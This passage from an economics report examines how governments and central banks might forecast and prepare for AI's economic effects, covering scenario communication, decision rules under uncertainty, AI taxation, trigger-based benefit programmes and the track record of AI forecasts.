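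Bernanke's approach has its own difficulties. A committee may not know how it would respond to a hypothetical event, and its response changes the scenario. In a BIS example, extra demand would raise inflation by two percentage points, but higher interest rates cut the increase to one. The published scenario then looks so mild that people may wonder why rates had to rise. In *The Bernanke Review*, edited by Aikman and Barwell, Tomasz Wieladek, an economist at the investment firm T. Rowe Price, warned that tying rate guidance to scenarios might raise the extra return that investors demand for holding British assets.

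Warsh's reticence seems to matter little for the next decision, since by mid-November traders were almost certain of a December rise without any hint from him. It matters more over a longer period, because where the Fed stops raising rates depends partly on whether officials think AI has raised the neutral rate, and investors can work that out only if officials explain how they would judge it.

### Do scenarios let officials avoid commitment?

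A forecaster who publishes several scenarios without probabilities can say afterwards that one of them covered whatever happened. Warsh's three scenarios are open to this criticism, especially because he expected an outcome outside all three to prove more accurate, so no result could show that he was wrong.

The Bank of England's scenarios led some officials to commit themselves. In May 2026, according to investingLive's *A slew of BOE officials are speaking including BOE head Bailey* (2026), the rate-setter Swati Dhingra said that policy looked tight enough to avoid a rise if Scenario B, the middle case, came about. Her colleague Sarah Breeden said the committee would have to move quickly, and possibly forcefully, if a long conflict began to push up other prices and wages. Because each official named a condition and a response, the public could check both statements later, even without a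 probability. By November the Bank expected inflation of about 5 per cent in mid-2027, far above the peak of a little over 3.5 per cent in the mildest scenario, and the committee raised its rate.

Probabilities would still have helped. A budget office or a business has to decide how much to prepare for each outcome, and a list without probabilities doesn't distinguish remote possibilities from likely ones. Economists have already produced such figures for AI. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* describes a survey by Karger and colleagues, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, in which economists gave a 14 per cent chance to "rapid" progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI would do years of research in days and could work in any home or factory. The figure may already be out of date, but it shows what the economists believed, and readers can compare it with a later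 survey.

Knowing how likely AI is to reach a given level of ability does not help much in forecasting the economy, however. In the same research, disagreement over how capable AI will become explained almost none of the variation in forecasts of growth in 2030. Disagreement over the economic effects of a given level of ability explained about fifty times as much, but still only 16 per cent. If Warsh had announced a 14 per cent chance of rapid progress, his audience would still have needed to know what economic effects he expected from it.

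Money and Banking also suggests that the Fed publish a record of how much it has revised its estimates of potential output and the neutral rate. Over 111 quarters, the average revision to the gap between actual and potential output was 1.2 percentage points. In 21 of them, the first estimate put output on the wrong side of potential. Bernanke wanted the Bank of England to report its errors for much the same reason. A forecaster can attach such a record to any of the six forms, including a single number.

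### What happens to "up to" when people repeat it

A forecast of "up to" £47 billion a year is wrong only if the gain is larger, so it is consistent with no gain at all. Such a figure means little without its conditions, which people may leave out when they repeat it.

Van der Bles and colleagues found in experiments that adding only "estimated" or "around" to a number had no detectable effect on how uncertain readers thought it was. They did not test "up to", which at least indicates that the figure could be lower. But if readers overlook one small qualifier, they may well overlook another and remember only the £47 billion.

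The British press release and the OECD database's description of the plan both kept the original conditions, but shorter texts left out more. The Reuters headline about Lane's estimate was easy to misread as a yearly gain, and Lane himself had not given a maximum. Bove's headline about the American debt probably confused one year's saving with a cut in the whole debt.

The criticism of "up to" is right but too narrow, because any figure can be quoted without its time period, units or conditions. A maximum misleads readers more when this happens, since everything it leaves out would have lowered their expectations. When ministers adopted the OECD's range in 2026, they could have written one sentence for journalists to quote whole, saying that AI might make the economy £55 billion to £140 billion larger in 2030 and that the budget assumed only about £20 billion.

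## Rules for deciding when forecasts disagree

An official who has published a range of forecasts still has to set one interest rate or one level of unemployment benefit. Economists have developed several rules for making such a choice without first settling which forecast is right. The rules often lead to different decisions because each requires different knowledge, some of which is missing for AI.

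### Three worlds and three policies

Suppose a government has to decide how much help to prepare for workers who lose their jobs to AI. It can start a moderate programme, a large one or none, and anything it starts now runs for ten years. AI may add 0.1, 0.8 or 3 percentage points a year to growth. The example assumes that faster growth brings more job losses, which need not be true. The table gives the country's losses over the decade in billions of dollars, counting both the hardship the government fails to relieve and the money it wastes. All the figures, including the probabilities, are invented.

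| Policy | AI adds 0.1 points (60% likely) | AI adds 0.8 points (30% likely) | AI adds 3 points (10% likely) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new programme | 0 | 40 | 400 |
| Moderate programme | 20 | 10 | 250 |
| Large programme | 120 | 90 | 50 |

The most familiar rule is to weight each outcome's loss by its probability and choose the policy with the smallest average loss. The moderate programme's average loss is 0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 250, or $40 billion, compared with $52 billion for no programme and $104 billion for the large one, so the government chooses the moderate programme. The rule relies on the probabilities, but even large errors in them may not change the choice. If the two milder worlds keep their relative odds, the moderate programme remains the best choice for any probability of the 3-point world between about 2 and 32 per cent.

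Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, studied a different problem, in which officials do not know how strongly their own policy will work. Suppose the moderate programme spends $50 billion to replace $50 billion of lost wages, but each dollar is equally likely to replace 50 cents or $1.50. Brainard's method counts the square of each miss, so large misses matter much more than small ones. The best response is then a fraction of the one that would be right under certainty:

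fraction = b² / (b² + s²)

Here b is the average effect of a dollar and s is its standard deviation, which measures how much the effect varies around that average. With b at 1 and s at 0.5, the fraction is 0.8, so the government should spend $40 billion. Spending the full $50 billion would leave it $25 billion short or $25 billion over, for an average squared miss of 625. Spending $40 billion would leave it $30 billion short or $10 billion over, for an average of 500. This is a reason to make the programme smaller, but it does not help the government choose between the three worlds.

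The minimax regret rule chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest, and it needs no probabilities. Regret is the difference between a policy's loss and the smallest loss possible in the same world. The largest regret is $350 billion with no programme and $200 billion with the moderate programme, both in the 3-point world, and $120 billion with the large programme, in the 0.1-point world. The government therefore chooses the large programme, although it has the highest average loss.

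The rule is attractive when experts cannot agree on probabilities, but its result depends heavily on which worlds officials list. Without the 3-point world, it would select the moderate programme. If officials added a world with the 18 per cent growth in Korinek and Suh's model, that world would probably determine the choice. Officials who use the rule therefore still have to decide whether an extreme outcome is possible, even though they need not estimate its probability.

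A government can also wait, which makes sense when a programme is hard to undo and a delay costs little. In the example, each year without the right programme costs $35 billion in the 3-point world and $3 billion in the 0.8-point world. If officials need two years to recognise which world they are in and legislators need two more to pass a law, the average loss is about $26 billion, below the moderate programme's $40 billion. But the largest regret from waiting is $140 billion, so an official who follows minimax regret would still start the large programme at once.

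The remaining rule is to pass the law now and have the right programme start automatically when an indicator crosses a threshold, which avoids the two-year delay for legislation. If the preparation costs $5 billion, the average loss falls to about $22 billion and the largest regret to $75 billion, both lower than under any other choice. But if an ordinary recession in the 0.1-point world set off the large programme by mistake, the country would pay for ten years of help it did not need. A chance of just over 5 per cent of that mistake would erase the law's advantage over waiting, so a threshold law is much safer if the programme also ends automatically.

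| Rule | What officials need to know | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh outcomes by probability | How likely each world is | The moderate programme |
| Brainard's caution | How uncertain the programme's effect is | The moderate programme, at four-fifths of its size |
| Minimax regret | Which worlds are possible | The large programme |
| Wait | How soon the evidence will arrive and what delay costs | No programme yet |
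| Commit to a threshold | Which indicator separates the worlds | A law now, a programme if needed |

### Interest rates without a forecast of AI

Central banks are in the best position to wait, because they can change an interest rate within weeks. In *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, the Fed's vice chair, Jefferson (2024), recalls that Greenspan held off rate rises in the 1990s by suggesting that the committee wait one more meeting. Jefferson regards this as an informal use of Brainard's principle.

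Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz, the economists who write the blog Money and Banking, advised the Fed in August 2026 to set policy in ways that do not depend heavily on knowing which AI scenario will occur. They would not have Warsh's task force forecast the size of AI's economic effect, because nobody can do so credibly enough for setting interest rates. Their main evidence is that mistakes about potential output last for years. From 2002 to 2014, every real-time estimate of the gap between actual and potential output was too pessimistic, by 1.5 percentage points on average. A large AI effect would be a change in trend growth, which is the hardest kind of change for the usual statistical methods to detect.

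They favour rules that rely less on such estimates. Suppose that for two years officials believe output is 1.5 per cent below potential when it is exactly at potential. Under the Taylor rule, which adds half the gap between output and potential, they would set the rate 0.75 points too low in both years. Under a "difference rule", they would change the rate in response to inflation and the change in the gap. Because the error is the same in both years, it cancels out when they calculate that change. The economist Athanasios Orphanides found that real-time errors in estimating the change in the gap were about a tenth as large as errors in estimating its level.

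Cecchetti and Schoenholtz accept that the improvement is only partial. If AI raised trend growth by 0.8 points and officials missed it, they would overestimate the annual change in the output gap by 0.8 points. With the same weight of one half, the interest rate would drift upward by an extra 0.4 points a year until falling inflation pulled it back. Difference rules therefore protect the Fed well against old mistakes about the level of potential output, but less well against mistakes about its growth rate, which AI is more likely to cause.

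They also advise the committee to move in small steps now, move decisively once the evidence distinguishes between the scenarios, and tell markets in advance that it will do so. But small steps have a drawback. According to the Banque de France (2024), a central bank that responds weakly because it is uncertain ends up having to do just as much, with inflation further from its target. When people take time to understand an inflation shock, the bank can be cautious at first, but not for long. Jefferson's advice, which is similar to minimax regret, is that officials who cannot attach probabilities to the dangers should often act more strongly than they would under certainty, especially if high inflation might become embedded in expectations.

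The two kinds of advice are more compatible than they seem because they concern different unknowns. In September 2026 the Fed could see that inflation was too high, but not how AI had affected potential output. It could reasonably respond firmly to inflation while giving little weight to any estimate of AI's effect.

The weakest part of the plan is the promise to act decisively later, because Cecchetti and Schoenholtz themselves think the evidence is years away. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey of economists behind their scenarios. Its unemployment forecasts for 2030 hardly differ between slow and rapid AI progress. The forecasts differ sharply for the share of working hours in which people use AI and for AI's share of electricity consumption. A St. Louis Fed study put the share of working hours at between 1.3 and 5.4 per cent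 in late 2024, and experts expect about 18 per cent by 2030.

Those indicators would show how fast AI was spreading, but a worker can use it for hours without producing much more. To measure its effect on productivity, an agency would have to link a firm's use of AI to its prices, staff and output, and no American agency can yet do that. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz want the Census Bureau and the two main economic statistics agencies to link these data together. Until they do, the Fed could announce that it will act on new evidence without being able to say what evidence would count.

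### Proposals for transformative AI

Governments cannot rebuild a tax or benefits system between two policy meetings, so economists who take transformative AI seriously want legislators to design some of the response before anyone knows whether the country will need it.

Their main worry is that income will move from workers to the owners of AI. Governments tax wages more heavily than profits, so they would lose revenue, about £2.30 in Britain for every £10 that moved. Public revenue could shrink as a share of the economy just as more people needed help.

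In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Anton Korinek and Lockwood consider responses that include taxes on consumption, capital, computing power and AI services, along with state investment funds. *Position* (2026), which builds on their work, treats consumption taxes as the main instrument while people remain the main consumers of what the economy produces. An investor who lives on AI dividends pays a consumption tax when she spends them, whatever has happened to wages. The same paper argues for research into a tax on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure use. If AI adds only 0.1 points a year, a token tax would be a poor choice because it would discourage firms from adopting a technology that was already spreading slowly.

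Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, focus on capital instead. In their framework, once AI can do every essential task, the computing hardware and robots it runs on become the scarce input, and the owners of that equipment receive a growing share of all income. Only policies that reach this income can then reduce inequality for long. They favour a basic income paid for by taxes on capital, or "universal basic capital", which gives everyone a share of the assets.

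One recommendation, a consumption tax, keeps revenue steady, while the other, shared ownership, narrows inequality. The better choice depends on which aim matters more and on where the owners of AI companies live. Growiec and colleagues point out that, for a country's own inequality, AI income that goes to foreigners is lost. A British or Australian capital tax would miss much of what American AI companies earn, but a consumption tax would still collect from everyone who spends at home.

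The most radical proposals would give the public a stake in AI companies. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June that would require large AI companies to give half their shares to a national fund, which would pay Americans 5 per cent of its value each year. President Trump said the same month that he supported the government holding shares in technology companies. In October Anthropic announced that it would put 5 per cent of its shares into a fund for public benefit, if its shareholders agree. The company would own this fund, so the public would not get a stake as it would under Sanders's bill.

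For every $1 trillion that the AI companies were worth, Sanders' fund would pay out $25 billion a year, or about $75 per American. If they came to be worth $20 trillion, the payment would be about $1,500 per American. A public stake therefore adjusts to the outcome without a threshold or any need for officials to measure job losses, which is a great advantage over the other proposals. But investors who expect to lose half of a successful company will put less money into starting one, and the country loses that investment even if AI turns out to matter little. A much smaller stake would pay out less, but it would keep most of the insurance value and discourage much less investment.

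The AI companies' proposals rely more on thresholds. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* includes a public wealth fund, higher taxes on capital, and cash, training and wage insurance that expand when disruption passes set thresholds. The extra benefits would phase out when conditions stabilised (The Next Web, 2026). Anthropic's economic policy framework (2026) sets numerical thresholds, with unemployment as the main trigger.

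| US unemployment | Main proposals in Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance for people who take lower-paid jobs, tax credits for firms that retrain and keep staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically in every state, monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out, measures to slow displacement |
| Unprecedented | Possibly basic income, state investment funds and shared equity, paid for by new taxes |

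The payments at 10 per cent would also go to new entrants who had searched for work without success, including the new graduates whom most existing measures miss. Waiting for a threshold would not suit the investment accounts, because they need years to grow. At an annual return of 7 per cent, $1,000 becomes about $2,000 in ten years and $3,900 in twenty. An account opened only after mass unemployment began would be worth little when its owner needed it.

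Both companies sell the technology that would cause the disruption, and their proposals partly serve their interests. Under Anthropic's framework, the government would not use rules to slow displacement until unemployment reached about 10%. Anthropic says such rules must apply to every company, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the rest. This is fair, but it also means that no company has to do anything until a government acts.

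### Can a threshold work?

The most common objection to triggers is that indicators lag. The United States already has a trigger, the Extended Benefits programme of 1970, which lengthens unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment. It can start late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass additional emergency extensions. Anthropic proposes making the extension automatic and uniform across the states, which would deal with the unevenness.

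The delay is harder to remove. Suppose the United States lost 300,000 jobs a month, as in the forecast of a 23 per cent fall in employment, and everyone who lost a job kept looking for another. With a labour force of about 170 million, unemployment would rise from 4 per cent to more than 5 per cent within six months but would take almost three years to reach 10. By then some ten million more people would be out of work. A threshold of 10 per cent therefore seems too high for the main expansion of benefits. A threshold based on the rise in unemployment, say one point within a year, would start help in the first year of such a crisis, but would also do so in most recessions. That is acceptable for unemployment benefits, which people need in a recession too, but not for a permanent basic income.

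National statistics may also miss the change altogether. US unemployment fell in November 2026 because people left the labour force, which would have moved the rate further from a trigger's threshold. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study expect labour's share of national income to respond more clearly, falling several points further by 2030 under rapid AI progress than under slow progress. Anthropic would watch that share, along with wages and labour force participation. But labour's share also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, and adding indicators makes it easier for politicians to dispute whether a trigger has been met. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job may be the best indicator to add to unemployment, because it counts people who have stopped looking for work. It is also little affected by retirement, though it would still miss most new graduates.

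Companies could manipulate some triggers. The Next Web describes OpenAI's trigger as a measure of job losses caused by AI, so firms facing higher taxes or bad publicity would have a reason to blame their layoffs on something else. A trigger based on national unemployment avoids this problem because no single employer can noticeably change the rate.

Legislators can repeal a threshold law, and they would be most tempted to do so when it began to cost money. An automatic increase makes benefits harder to block, because opponents have to win a vote to take them away instead of just delaying a vote to grant them. Brookings cites Social Security and Medicare, the US pension and health programmes for older people, as bargains that have outlasted changes of government. Accounts that people already own would probably be hard to take back for the same reason.

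The strongest objection to such rules is that change might come too fast for them to help. During the pandemic, many US states ran unemployment benefits on old computer systems that could not handle the number of claims. These states took months to carry out emergency extensions and wrongly paid out billions of dollars. Even a perfect trigger would have been of little use to someone waiting for a payment. Job losses could also come faster than the models suggest. According to Fortune (2026), the scenario model that Anthropic published in September calculates output from the supply side alone and ignores whether people who have lost their incomes can still buy what the economy produces. If they spend less, other firms will cut jobs too.

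The practical response is to rebuild the payment systems now, since they would be useful in any recession. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026), economists at Google DeepMind, judge eleven policies partly by whether they would work in different scenarios, and better payment systems easily pass that test. But they would not be enough if AI replaced most work within a year or two. Only slowing the technology would then give governments time, and officials would have to decide to do so before unemployment figures showed the need. In that case, a threshold based on what AI can do would be more useful than one based on jobs, although nobody has yet reliably linked AI capabilities to effects on jobs.

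### How much weight the high estimates deserve

Much of the case for preparing early depends on how likely the high estimates are. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer who tracks AI forecasts, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic.

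| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd's own forecast) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major unsolved problem in mathematics (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | about 2054 | September 2026 |
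| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and the record looks less one-sided with a different selection. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts for several 2025 tests were mostly close to the actual results. Forecasters expected a score of 40 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of that year and the result was 40.7, but their forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 points too low. The errors were larger when progress sped up in 2026.

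Some forecasts also predicted faster progress than occurred. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves extremely quickly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and by July they had raised the figure to about 75 per cent. Todd estimates 70 to 90 per cent. Progress has therefore been slower than in one of the most aggressive published scenarios, but much closer to it than to most expert forecasts.

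None of these results measures national productivity. Todd, like most forecasters, had expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he says it hasn't had one. In July, Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, reached the same conclusion about jobs (Fortune, 2026). Revenue is a better guide than test scores because customers pay only for what they find useful, but $100 billion is about 0.3 per cent of US GDP, and some of it comes from abroad. That revenue is also a cost to the firms that use AI, so their productivity rises only if AI saves or earns them more than they spend on it.

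Economists who expect rapid progress in AI do not necessarily expect explosive growth. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the median forecast for US productivity growth in 2050 is 2 per cent a year if AI progresses slowly and 4 per cent if it progresses rapidly, although a few respondents expected total growth of more than 10 per cent a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 were higher than those of most government agencies, which are closer to 2 per cent. Official forecasts could therefore be too low even if forecasts of explosive growth are wrong.

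The probability of a 3-point world is the chance of rapid AI progress multiplied by the chance that such progress would add 3 points a year to growth within ten years. Todd's scoring is a good reason to raise the economists' 14 per cent chance of rapid progress by 2030, perhaps to 40 per cent. If rapid progress then had a one in four chance of producing that growth, the 3-point world would have a probability of 10 per cent, as in the invented example. The large programme became the best choice on average at 32 per cent. Officials would reach that figure if they believed there was something like an 80 per cent chance of rapid progress and a 40 per cent chance that it would produce that growth.

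Current evidence supports giving the high estimates enough weight to justify better payment systems, threshold laws and perhaps a small public stake in AI companies, but not enough for a government to spend the expected revenue in advance. A wave of solved mathematical problems is much stronger evidence that AI will progress rapidly than that this progress will produce economic growth. Faster productivity growth in industries that use AI but do not make it would be evidence of that economic effect, but neither the American nor the British figures clearly show it yet.
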